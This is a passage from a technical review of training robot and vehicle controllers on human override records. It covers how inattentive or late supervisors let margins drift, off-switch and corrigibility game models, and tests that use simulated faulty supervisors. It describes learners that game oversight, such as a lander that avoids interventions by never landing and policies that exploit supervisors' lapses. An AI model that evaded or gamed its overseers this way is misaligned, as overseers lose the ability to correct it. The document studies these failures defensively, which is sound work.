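|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0.84 | 5% | 83% |
| 0.05 or below | none | below 5% | approaches 100% |

The third column shows a problem with monitoring safety by counting overrides. The count is the same at 0.84 metres as at 1.29, even though an attentive operator would reject five out of six passes at the closer distance.

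The margin also shrinks much faster when attention is already low. It shrinks by 13 centimetres as attention falls from 1 to 0.3, and by another 32 as attention falls from 0.3 to 0.06. The last step, from 0.07 to 0.06, accounts for 7 of those 32 centimetres. At 0.05, the operator could override every pass she sees without exceeding the 5% limit, so nothing in the model stops the controller before it touches the van.

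These results depend heavily on the 5% limit. For a limit *t*, the 20*a* in the formula becomes *a*/*t*, so only the ratio of attention to limit matters. An engineer who knew that attention was 0.3 could lower the limit to 1.5% and restore the full 1.29 metres. If attention were 0.06, the limit would have to be 0.3%, and the engineer would need a long record to measure a rate as low as 0.3%.

The margin also depends on the 0.1 in the operator's curve, which describes how gradually her objections set in as the gap closes. If it were 0.2, the resting margin would fall from 1.59 to 0.68 metres over the same range of attention, from 1 to 0.06. If it were 0.01, meaning the operator objects almost exactly at one metre, the margin would fall only from 1.03 to 0.98 metres. A sharp threshold therefore protects the margin well until attention reaches the limit, then abruptly stops protecting it.

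The least realistic assumption may be that attention does not depend on the margin. If any pass closer than 0.7 metres makes the operator look up, the controller stops reducing the margin at about 0.7 metres even when her usual attention rate is below 0.05, because she overrides about 95% of the passes she watches at that distance. Her tolerance may also vary. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that a supervisor might be very strict in safety-critical situations and much less strict elsewhere, which a single curve cannot represent. Both effects would limit the drift, but complacency would lower attention over time and keep the margin shrinking toward the values further down the table.

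If the engineers pool a long record, the resting point is the same whether operators watch 30% of passes or 30% of shifts, because the average number of overrides is the same. Leaving whole shifts unwatched invalidates only the evidence calculation. But if the engineers retrain on a single week when nobody was watching, the record contains no overrides and the controller moves closer.

### The off-switch game

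There is a well-known model in which a human's decision not to intervene does count as proof of approval. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. U can be positive or negative. The human knows it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human, and it moves first. It can:

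- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either presses the off switch, for 0, or lets the robot proceed, for U.

Suppose a close pass is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A rational human presses the switch exactly when the pass's value, U, is negative, so waiting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average.

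If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever probabilities the robot starts with. Waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, and no choice the robot makes without knowing U can improve on that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's silence is informative here because she lets the robot proceed only if U is not negative.

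They contrast this with a switch that lightning might trip. If an interruption is equally likely for good and bad actions, waiting yields some fraction of the average value of U, which never exceeds the better of acting and switching off. An operator who never looks up is an extreme case. She lets every action proceed, so waiting for her yields the same value as acting at once.

#### A human who makes mistakes

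Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs, letting the robot proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

E[π′] is the average rate at which her willingness to let the robot proceed rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what her judgement adds, and the second is what the robot would lose if her interruptions came at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better by ignoring her. Their example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor.

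With β at 1, a human who makes this kind of mistake still catches nearly all the seriously bad actions, unlike an operator who is looking at her phone. She lets through 38% of actions worth −0.5 but fewer than 1% of actions worth −5.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the human separate chances of being right about good actions and about bad ones, which makes it possible to describe an operator whose only mistake is silence. In the example, let q be the chance that she stops the bad pass. Waiting then yields 0.8 × 1 − (1 − q) × 0.2 × 5, which simplifies to q − 0.2. (Their main theorem, as printed, has q in place of 1 − q, but the proof has it the right way round.)

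If the operator stops 95% of the bad passes she watches, and she watches a fraction *a* of them, then *q*, the share of all bad passes she stops, is 0.95*a*. Waiting yields 0.75 with constant attention, 0.085 at an attention rate of 0.3 and −0.105 at 0.1. When the attention rate is below about 0.21, the robot should switch itself off, or in practice slow down or give the van more room. Inattention alone gives it no reason to disable the switch, since acting at once yields −0.2 and this operator never stops a good pass. The danger is that a robot that assumes constant attention will calculate a value of 0.75, wait, and go ahead when she doesn't object.

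*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, describes the same failure in general terms. If a robot assumes a fallible human is rational and she mistakenly approves a plan with subtly harmful effects, it will draw false conclusions about what she wants and act on them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that designers should expect errors in a first version and want it to accept redirection anyway. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey would prefer a guarantee that rests on one small verified module rather than on an entire probability distribution being right. A wrong attention rate is the kind of error that worries him.

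Repetition makes the error worse. The game lasts one round, but a learner retrained on override data carries its conclusions from one round to the next. It waits because it is uncertain, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that a robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, even with a human whose rationality is limited. Counting three silent passes at a factor of 20 each would cut the probability that the close pass is bad from 20% to about 0.003%, whereas the true factor for an attention rate of 0.3 would cut it to 8%. A robot that uses the factor of 20 has almost nothing left to gain by waiting, so it should stop asking if asking takes even a little time.

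#### Costs and blind spots

The game also assumes that there is no penalty for pressing the switch. If there is a penalty of c, a rational operator steps in only when U is below −c, so her silence shows only that the pass was no worse than −c.

She must also be able to see what matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the human and the robot different pieces of information. In their example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. The two versions are equally likely, and so are the two kinds of code. Each cell gives the value of running the code:

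| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse the code on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The pair then averages 1. Half of the runs she allows fail, although she is attentive and perfectly rational. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the pair averages 1.75.

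A remote operator whose camera does not show the near side of the van is in a similar position. Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer to the human without loss if the human already has all the relevant information the robot has.

### When silence is good evidence

In the Pac-Man experiment, the game paused after each move so that people could judge it, and they had an easy way to object. The 26 participants still gave no response 30% of the time, and the program learned better when it counted those silences as approval. Cederborg and colleagues caution that the recorded moves were better than random, so a program could improve just by favouring moves it had seen in the videos.

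Telling people in advance that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake did not help. On one of the two boards, data from people who were told this produced an average score of 371, compared with 413 for data from people who were not. The program scored 354 with no teacher.

An operator in a moving vehicle gets no pause, so an engineer needs another way to tell whether an operator who didn't override was watching. Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, gave their learner this information directly. Their robot pushed a cup around a table, trying new actions while a person was watching and keeping to approved ones when nobody was. In simulation, with someone watching for 20 of 100 episodes, it collected 44% more reward than a version that ignored attention. With constant watching, the advantage shrank to 6%. In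 a trial with ten people and a real arm, the difference was not statistically significant.

An engineer can infer far more from an operator's silence by knowing which passes she watched than by knowing only her average attention rate. Ten silent passes at an attention rate of 0.3, with attention independent from pass to pass, multiply the odds of "acceptable" by about 29. If the engineer knows that she watched exactly three of the ten, those three multiply the odds by 8,000 and the other seven leave them unchanged. Both figures assume that her errors of judgement are also independent. If she lets some bad passes through because she believes the vehicle is narrower than it is, she will make the same mistake every time. With a 5% chance that she holds such a belief, the factor can never exceed 20.

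## Testing a learner with passive, late and inconsistent supervisors

Before putting a real operator in charge, an engineer can test how a training method copes with an inattentive one by using a program as the supervisor. The program monitors a simulated controller and overrides it according to a rule with adjustable settings, such as how bad an action must be to trigger an override, how late the override arrives and how often the program misses a bad action. The engineer trains the same method from the same starting policy under several settings, then switches the supervisor off and compares how the resulting policies behave. Because the engineer wrote the rule, they know which steps without an override were lapses, which they could not tell from a real operator's log.

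Published tests often use a supervisor whose attention never lapses. In *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), a study of learning from corrections, a scripted teacher gives feedback every second step if the learner's action differs from its own by more than 0.2. A scripted teacher makes experiments repeatable, but good results with one don't show how well the method would work with an operator who is also answering calls.

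### A supervisor who is too strict or too tolerant

Spencer and colleagues varied the intervention threshold of a simulated expert while training a car with Expert Intervention Learning, their method that labels steps good enough when the expert doesn't intervene. The expert had a hand-tuned cost for every action. It took control when the cost of the learner's action rose above the threshold and drove until the cost fell below it again. They tried five thresholds, from −1 for an expert who objected to small faults to 1 for one who rarely objected. After 200 steps, they used the expert's costs to measure how much worse the learner's actions were than the expert's on a fixed set of situations.

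Intermediate intervention thresholds gave the best results. A very strict expert kept the car out of trouble, so the learner saw few of the situations its own mistakes would lead to, and the expert had to drive for more steps. A very tolerant expert gave the learner almost no corrections.

The car in these tests started with deliberately bad settings and one example drive, so it drove visibly badly when the expert was passive. The problem would be harder to see in a delivery vehicle that already drives well. A passive operator would leave a record with few or no overrides, and the retrained policy might look fine until someone measured its safety margins. A test should therefore start from the policy that the engineer plans to retrain.

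### A supervisor whose standards vary

The expert in the threshold test was consistent. Spencer and colleagues tested a less consistent one in a simplified car-racing game with three steering choices and an image reduced to eight by eight pixels. This expert was a small neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it let some bad situations pass and interrupted some good ones.

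Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger, which trains only on the expert's takeovers, both learned faster than DAgger at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues attribute the plateau to the inconsistent scores. No policy can match labels that contradict each other, and the policy that training produces depends partly on where it started. Since HG-DAgger ignores silent steps, counting silence as approval can't be the only cause of the plateau.

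Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the ceiling, because the learner received the expert network's internal features and had to learn only its final layer. But the racing game had no consistent expert for comparison, so the expert's imperfect driving could also have caused the ceiling.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that human operators with different levels of expertise intervened at different times and chose different waypoints. Experts' waypoints varied little. The scenario affected timing more than expertise did, so a simulated supervisor's behavior should vary with the situation as well as with the person being simulated.

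### A supervisor who overrides later as the policy improves

Zhu and colleagues gave the human experts supervising their simulated car a low target threshold at first and raised it after each fixed number of overrides, to imitate growing trust. The experts treated the target as guidance. After each takeover, they reported how late it had really been on a four-level scale:

1. The car made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly.
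2. The car made a serious mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, slowed down a lot or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. The car was about to fail unless the expert acted immediately.
4. The car had already crashed, or the expert had taken over but could not prevent the failure.

The experts can also give these labels after all the driving is finished. Zhu and colleagues added some unsupervised runs and automatically assigned level 4 to any that ended in failure.

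#### Ranking stretches of driving

The method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, compares short stretches of driving of equal length. It ranks a stretch that ended in an override below one that did not, provided that the overridden stretch's threshold was at least as high as the other's.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's operator was alert on Monday, with a threshold of 1, and distracted on Tuesday, with a threshold of 3. A stretch that ended in an override on Tuesday must have contained serious mistakes, so it ranks as worse than the silent stretches from either day. A stretch that ended in an override on Monday ranks as worse than only Monday's silent stretches, because the operator may have let equally bad mistakes pass on Tuesday.

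Silence is weaker evidence of approval when the operator's threshold is high. If the threshold on an unwatched pass was 4, the method ranks that pass above only those stretches that ended in a level 4 override. This works only if the threshold recorded for the silent stretch is correct, but the experts reported their thresholds only after takeovers.

#### Turning rankings into costs

The program then learns a cost for each action in each situation and adds these up over a stretch. If stretches A and B have total costs C(A) and C(B), the model's probability that A is the worse one is

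P(A is worse) = exp(C(A)) / (exp(C(A)) + exp(C(B)))

With total penalties of 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the penalties to make the recorded rankings more probable. An action that appears mainly in stretches before overrides gets a high penalty, while one that is also common in stretches without overrides keeps a low one. The program can therefore look back over a long period without treating every step in it as bad.

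Rankings alone did not constrain the costs enough, so Zhu and colleagues also added random errors to the experts' actions and trained the program to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the error. For instance, if an expert steered 10 degrees left, steering 13 degrees left would have a cost of 3, before any scaling. The final policy keeps the predicted cost low in every situation and imitates the expert during takeovers.

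### What late overrides did in driving and walking tasks

Zhu and colleagues compared five methods on a four-lane highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection with an unprotected left turn. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Distance and speed are in the simulator's own units. In the preference method, experts compared pairs of driving stretches. The noisy-expert method learned costs only from the altered expert actions.

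| Method | Highway distance | Highway speed | Highway runs ended early | Roundabout runs ended early | Intersection runs ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 2.77 | 1.00 | 0.299 | 0.438 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 2.34 | 0.85 | 0.362 | 0.449 |
| Preference method | 513 | 2.30 | 0.83 | 0.319 | 0.455 |
| Noisy-expert method | 381 | 2.18 | 0.84 | 0.401 | 0.453 |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 928 | 2.23 | 0.34 | 0.236 | 0.399 |

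On the highway, Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest of the five and failed in every run. Zhu and colleagues think late overrides caused it to label dangerous driving as good enough, and the result fits that explanation. They had tried to allow for lateness by labelling steps as good only if they came more than 30 steps before an override.

At the roundabout, though, Expert Intervention Learning failed less often than HG-DAgger, which ignores silence. The difference was 0.063, or about one standard deviation. The two methods were almost level at the intersection. Judged by the rate of early endings, learning from silence was disastrous on the highway but did no harm in the other two tasks. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the highway result was so different.

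The highway comparison also had no group of runs with prompt overrides, so it can't show that lateness caused the failures. A variant of the researchers' own method accounted for lateness but left out the costs from altered expert actions. It failed in 99% of highway runs and drove at 3.01, even faster than Expert Intervention Learning. This suggests another possible cause: a learner that infers costs only from where overrides did and didn't happen may drive recklessly unless something else constrains those costs. The descriptions of the preference and noisy-expert methods include such a constraint, but the description of Expert Intervention Learning doesn't mention one.

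Learning from Delayed Interventions also had more information than HG-DAgger. Without the unsupervised runs, it failed in 50% of highway runs instead of 34%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' own lateness labels with the scheduled targets, it failed in 58%, and the average distance fell from 928 to 706. Both failure rates are well below HG-DAgger's 85%. The 58% figure is probably the better guide for an engineer whose operators can't reliably say how late they were.

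#### Changing only the delay

Zhu and colleagues tested lateness more cleanly with a walking task. The learner controlled a simulated humanoid too complicated for a person to steer, so a trained expert policy supervised the learner. The expert intervened when the sum of the squared differences between its actions and the learner's exceeded a threshold. They trained HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of expert data that differed in how late the interventions came.

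| Average delay of interventions | Reward | Termination figure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

Zhu and colleagues give no unit for the termination figures, which may be percentages or counts. Unlike the highway figures, they cannot be proportions of runs, because they are greater than one. In either unit, the figure for high delay is about three times the figure for low delay.

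HG-DAgger discards silent steps, so wrongly approving them can't explain this decline. The recoveries themselves taught less when they came late.

#### People can become stricter with a better robot

Zhu and colleagues assumed that better performance makes supervisors more tolerant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expected the same but found that it made supervisors less tolerant. Each of their 60 participants supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to place shapes in matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded on 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

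People supervising the better robot missed 2.8% of the corrections it needed, compared with 11.3% for the worse one. They also corrected 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse robot. When the arm moved directly and efficiently, people stepped in after an average of 13.5 seconds with the better robot and 14.3 seconds with the worse one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more from the better robot and gave the other one the benefit of the doubt.

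This doesn't rule out complacency with a reliable vehicle. Even the better robot would have failed on a quarter of its attempts, so its supervisors had frequent reminders to watch. They also believed each success would earn them extra money, and supervising was their only task. But the study is a good reason to test supervisors whose thresholds fall as the policy improves, as well as those whose thresholds rise.

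### When avoiding overrides does not settle the task

A learner can satisfy its supervisor and still fail to do its job. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa analyse this problem in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and calculate its override rate as

override rate = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of steps on which the policy takes action a in situation s, with later steps counting less, and φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor overrides that action. The sum runs over all situations and actions.

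Suppose the delivery vehicle can do only four things when it meets a parked van: pass at 1.2, 0.8 or 0.5 metres, or stop behind the van and stay there. A policy sets how often the vehicle chooses each option, as four shares that add up to one. The possible policies fill a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners, where each corner is a policy that always chooses the same option.

If the operator overrides only the half-metre passes, every mix of the other three options has an override rate of zero. Those mixes form one triangular face of the tetrahedron, and one corner of that face is the policy of waiting behind the van forever. If the operator also overrides passes at 0.8 metres, only the edge between passing at 1.2 metres and waiting forever remains. The overrides single out passing at 1.2 metres only if she overrides waiting too.

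The same reasoning applies to tasks with many situations, although the solid then has too many dimensions to draw. The policies with the lowest override rate always form a corner, an edge or a larger face of the solid. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true task reward between any two policies on that face. If the difference is small, any policy on the face does almost as well as the best one there.

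If the operator is equally likely to be inattentive in every situation, the face does not change. At an attention rate of 0.3, for example, every override probability falls to 30% of its former value, and those that were zero stay zero. The face can grow if the operator never watches certain situations, because bad actions there no longer add to the override rate. Knowing which situations the operator never watches can therefore be more informative than knowing the average attention rate.

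#### The lander that stayed in the air

In a simulated lunar lander task, the supervisor stopped the run whenever the craft descended too quickly near the ground. RLIF, the method that penalises takeovers, learned to avoid overrides by staying away from the ground instead of landing.

The proposed fix is Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It also penalises overrides, but adds a smaller penalty for departing from the prior policy, which the controller had before retraining. A weight, ω, determines how much departures matter. A prior policy trained on demonstrations of landing already contains some information about the task that the overrides leave out.

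In the van example, suppose the prior policy passes at 1.2 metres 30% of the time, at 0.8 metres 40% and at 0.5 metres 25%, and waits forever 5% of the time. The operator overrides only the half-metre passes. With a very small ω, RIFT removes those passes and scales up the other options proportionally, to 40%, 53% and 7%. RLIF chooses evenly among options with equal reward, so it would choose each remaining option a third of the time and leave the vehicle stuck behind one van in three.

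Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under RIFT's objective never has a higher override rate than the prior policy, and has a lower one unless the prior is already at the minimum. The guarantee does not cover margins that nobody is watching. If the operator never overrides half-metre passes, RIFT leaves them at 25%, which is still better than moving closer. Without any overrides, RIFT's objective does not favour changing the policy.

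That protection could weaken over repeated retraining. If an engineer adds a reward for speed and uses each new policy as the prior for the next round, the penalty in each round applies only to the latest change. Small reductions in the margin could then add up, so the engineer should also measure how far each new policy is from the original.

#### Late, missed and needless overrides

Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods with emergency stops alone, so neither learned from corrective driving. A trained expert policy acted as supervisor and stopped the learner when the learner's action was worse than the expert's by more than a set amount. The table gives some of the success rates on the lunar lander, measured without a supervisor once training had ended.

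| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 16 steps late | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 steps late | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Misses 80% of steps that warrant an override | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of steps that warrant an override | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Needless override in 90% of otherwise successful runs | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Needless override in 99% of otherwise successful runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

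RLIF's results varied widely between repetitions, with 95% confidence intervals of around ±0.2 in many conditions, but its performance clearly collapsed at a delay of 32 steps. RIFT coped with every delay tested and with most of the missed overrides. Very frequent needless overrides harmed its performance more, because they end runs early and the learner gets no data on what would have happened next.

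These faults are milder than real complacency in two ways. First, the supervisor's misses were independent from step to step, so even if it misses 99% of the steps that warrant an override, it has a 63% chance of reacting at least once during 100 such steps. An operator who ignores 99% of whole shifts would react to only 1% of dangers, however long each lasted. Second, if a run ended before a late override was due, the program recorded the override on the final step, whereas a real operator who looks up after the vehicle has passed the van leaves no override.

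#### Where the repair fails

RIFT depends on the task information in its prior policy. If the prior chooses every action equally often, RIFT is the same as RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues also built a prior by training a policy only to avoid overrides. That policy succeeded nearly half of the time, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate, because the prior contained no task information beyond what the overrides already provided.

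No other rule for choosing among override-free policies can solve this in general. If at least two such policies behave differently, then whichever one the rule picks, another would have been better for some possible task. The learner must get the information that the vehicle has to pass the van from a source other than the override record.

RIFT can also fail when the supervisor overlooks some kinds of error. When the supervisor reacted only to horizontal movement, some of the trained landers hit the ground, because the supervisor never objected to a fast descent and the prior policy wasn't good enough to prevent one. For the delivery vehicle, the equivalent would be an operator who overrides sudden steering but never overrides a smooth pass that is too close.

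A coding error can have a similar effect if the learning program treats an emergency stop as the natural end of a task, after which there is no more reward to collect. When Pronovost and colleagues made this error, the policy learned to avoid stops even with the override penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed the error by estimating the value of continuing from the moment of the stop.

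Pronovost and colleagues used simulated supervisors instead of human subjects because it is hard to control exactly when a person intervenes. Their results show how the methods respond to specified faults, but not which faults a real operator would have.

### Checking the simulated supervisor against people

The choice of simulated supervisor can change which training method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared three simulated supervisors with real people. The first intervened when the robot's current action was poor, much like the supervisor in the lunar lander tests. The second intervened at random, as often as people did. The third, their own, intervened mainly when the robot had made too little progress over the preceding steps.

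They checked each supervisor against recordings of people that they had set aside:

| Simulated supervisor | Share of human interventions it predicted | Share of its interventions that matched a human one |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to lack of progress | 61% | 17.5% |
| Reacts to poor actions | 45% | 11% |
| Random | 8% | 8% |

Even the best of the three simulated supervisors produced almost five false alarms for every correct prediction. It was better at predicting which training methods would succeed. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and the methods ranked in the same order with the progress-based supervisor as with the people. The supervisor that reacted to poor actions made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people.

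This is encouraging for comparing methods by task success, but it does not validate the supervisor for measuring margins, because Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by how often the robot finished its task. Their supervisor also has no setting for whether anyone is watching. An engineer measuring margins would need to add one and check it against recordings of operators on the actual vehicle.

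### A test procedure

None of these experiments directly tested whether a controller keeps narrower margins when its supervisor pays less attention. Spencer and colleagues measured distance from obstacles only on the physical car, with an expert who had trained to be consistent. The other experiments with faulty supervisors measured task success, reward, speed or crashes, so a test for the delivery vehicle has to record the margin as well.

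The engineer starts with the policy now in use and the rewards planned for retraining, including any reward for speed. Leaving out that reward could remove the pressure towards closer passes and make the method look safer than it is. The reference is an attentive supervisor that might override half of the passes at 1.0 metre, as in the earlier calculation, and nearly all much closer passes. The engineer then introduces one fault at a time. The ranges below are starting points for this vehicle, not limits taken from the studies.

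| Fault | What to vary | Range to try |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict or too tolerant | Margin at which the supervisor overrides half of the passes | 1.3 to 0.3 metres |
| Not watching | Attention rate | 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 |
| Late | Time from the first unacceptable moment to the override | 0 to 4 seconds |
| Inconsistent | Random variation in the threshold between passes | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.3 metres |
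| Changing trust | Threshold as the policy improves | More tolerant, unchanged and stricter |
| Needless overrides | Share of acceptable passes overridden | 0 to 50% |
| Blind spot | A hazard that the supervisor never overrides | One hazard at a time |
| Watching progress only | What triggers an override | Lack of progress instead of a small margin |

For each attention rate, the engineer should run one version in which attention varies independently between passes and another in which the supervisor misses whole shifts. In a third version, the supervisor can look up whenever the gap falls below 0.7 metres. In the late condition, an override that comes due after the vehicle has cleared the van should not be recorded. After testing the faults separately, the engineer should combine those that are likely to occur together, such as low attention and late reactions.

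One round of retraining is not enough to detect gradual drift. The engineer should repeat the cycle of driving and retraining until the margin stops changing or falls below a safety limit, and run this whole test several times with different random starting points. Every condition needs the same number of rounds and the same amount of driving. Otherwise, a policy may keep a wider margin only because it has had less training.

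After each round, the new policy drives a fixed set of passes with no supervisor. The main measurement is the smallest gap during each pass. The average of these gaps can hide dangerous passes. If 95 passes leave 1.2 metres and 5 leave 0.2, the average is still 1.15. The engineer should report the 5th percentile of the gaps, along with the smallest gap overall and the vehicle's speed at that moment. Time to collision is also useful when the vehicle is heading towards the van.

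The engineer needs two override rates. The first is the rate under the faulty supervisor used in training, which is what a real log would contain. The second is the share of the same passes that the attentive reference supervisor would override under its rule. If the reference rate rises while the logged rate stays level, the policy has learned to rely on the faulty supervisor's lapses.

The test also gives the engineer a minimum attention rate. If the closest passes remain acceptable at 0.3 but not at 0.1, the engineer should retrain on a record only if there is evidence that its operators were watching at least 30% of the time.

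## Finding out whether operators were watching and would have intervened

An engineer can use simulated supervisors to work out how much attention a training method needs, but not whether the delivery vehicle's operators were that attentive. An eye tracker can detect that an operator didn't look at a bad pass. If the operator did look, the engineer needs other checks to tell whether they expected the vehicle to straighten up or didn't mind the bad pass.

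### Monitoring alongside other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, describe their flight-simulator experiments as the first evidence that complacency affects performance. Their 40 participants kept an aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected was constant in some conditions, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, participants missed substantially more of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant.

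This result compares constant reliability with changing reliability, so people may relax because a machine has become predictable rather than because it performs well. If so, a controller that makes the same small mistakes every day could also lead them to relax.

When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This fits the 2010 review of complacency experiments, which concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention.

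A more recent experiment measured something closer to an override. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves. At the same time, they had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball on a second screen. They could interrupt the robot and collect an item themselves, and did so at a rate of 9.5%, compared with 17.3% in the researchers' earlier study, which had no second task. Divided attention would explain the drop, but other differences between the studies could have contributed.

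Mangalindan and Srivastava also fitted a formula for the probability that a student leaves the robot alone. For items behind an obstacle, where the robot succeeded 75% of the time, it is

P(no interruption) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)))

T is the student's trust in the robot, roughly on the 11-point scale students used to report it. G is the student's engagement with the ball task, where 10 corresponds to nearly perfect tracking. With trust at 7, a student tracking at 85% interrupts the robot 11% of the time, and one tracking at 50% interrupts it 33% of the time. Lowering the first student's trust from 7 to 5 has less effect, raising the rate from 11% to 15%. When no obstacle was in the way of an item, students almost never interrupted.

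The formula doesn't show that the ball distracted people from the robot, because a student worried about the robot would watch it and track the ball badly, producing the same pattern. Either way, performance on other work is a useful clue. If a remote operator answers more calls per hour while her overrides fall, the engineer has a reason to look more closely at her silent steps.

Mangalindan and Srivastava say that people watched the robot more closely after it failed. Their estimates support this for the slow ball, where people engaged less with the ball task after a failure. With the faster ball, they engaged less after a failure if the robot then asked for help, but slightly more if it carried on by itself. An occasional mistake may therefore not be enough to bring an operator's attention back.

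#### A better robot with more attentive supervisors

In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, people missed fewer necessary corrections with the better robot. They also missed fewer in the second half of the session than in the first, which is some evidence against a steady decline in monitoring. They may have become more watchful, or they may have learned what the robot's mistakes looked like.

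Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating silence as less reliable when a robot is highly competent. They report that failures made up 7.1% of the attempts people left uncorrected with the better robot and 4.1% with the worse one, but those figures don't fit their other results. The better robot would have failed on 16 of its 64 attempts, and people missed 2.8% of those failures, or about 0.4 per person. People also left about 43 good attempts alone, so failures should make up about 1% of the uncorrected attempts. The same calculation for the worse robot gives about 26%.

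If the miss rates are right, the absence of an override was much better evidence that the robot was acting correctly in the case of the better robot, because that robot failed less often and people caught a larger share of its failures. The same may not be true of a vehicle that goes weeks without an obvious mistake.

### Looking at the hazard without acting

In three test-track experiments described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a total of 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to intervene to avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

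The researchers conclude that looking at the threat is not enough and that drivers must also understand that they need to act. An eye tracker would have recorded all 21 of these drivers as attentive.

The earlier calculation assumed that a watching operator overrides 95% of unacceptable passes, so each silent pass that the operator definitely watched counted as a factor of 20 in favour of "acceptable". If 28% of watching operators fail to act, the factor falls to 1/0.28, or about 3.6, and an engineer can learn less from each pass. Further silent passes add little if operators fail to act because of a settled belief that the vehicle will look after itself.

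The 28% comes from a single surprise on a test track, and it may include drivers who reacted too late or judged that a bag was not worth swerving for. An operator who deals with parked vans all day could do better or worse, so 3.6 is only an illustration.

A driver's earlier behaviour may give some warning. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from the whole drive for 54 of these participants to develop an algorithm to predict who would crash. The researchers identified three patterns of behaviour that preceded the conflict. This is a reason to keep gaze and steering data from the whole shift, not only from the few seconds around each van.

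### What makes a watching operator step in

An operator who is watching and ready to act may still respond to something other than the margin. In the robot-arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, all eight participants responded to stalled progress rather than to a poor action at that moment, on all three tasks and over 24 training runs.

They measured progress with a value function that estimates how close the robot is to finishing. If each step of delay reduces the value by 1%, a robot 50 steps from finishing has a value of about 0.61. Ten steps later, the value is 0.67 if the robot has moved steadily and still 0.61 if it has stalled. People would tend to interrupt the stalled robot.

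The study's setup may explain some of this. According to its written procedure, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the result partly reflects those instructions. The robots were also still learning, and people controlled them for about a fifth of recorded steps. Operators of a mature vehicle take over far less often and may respond to different things.

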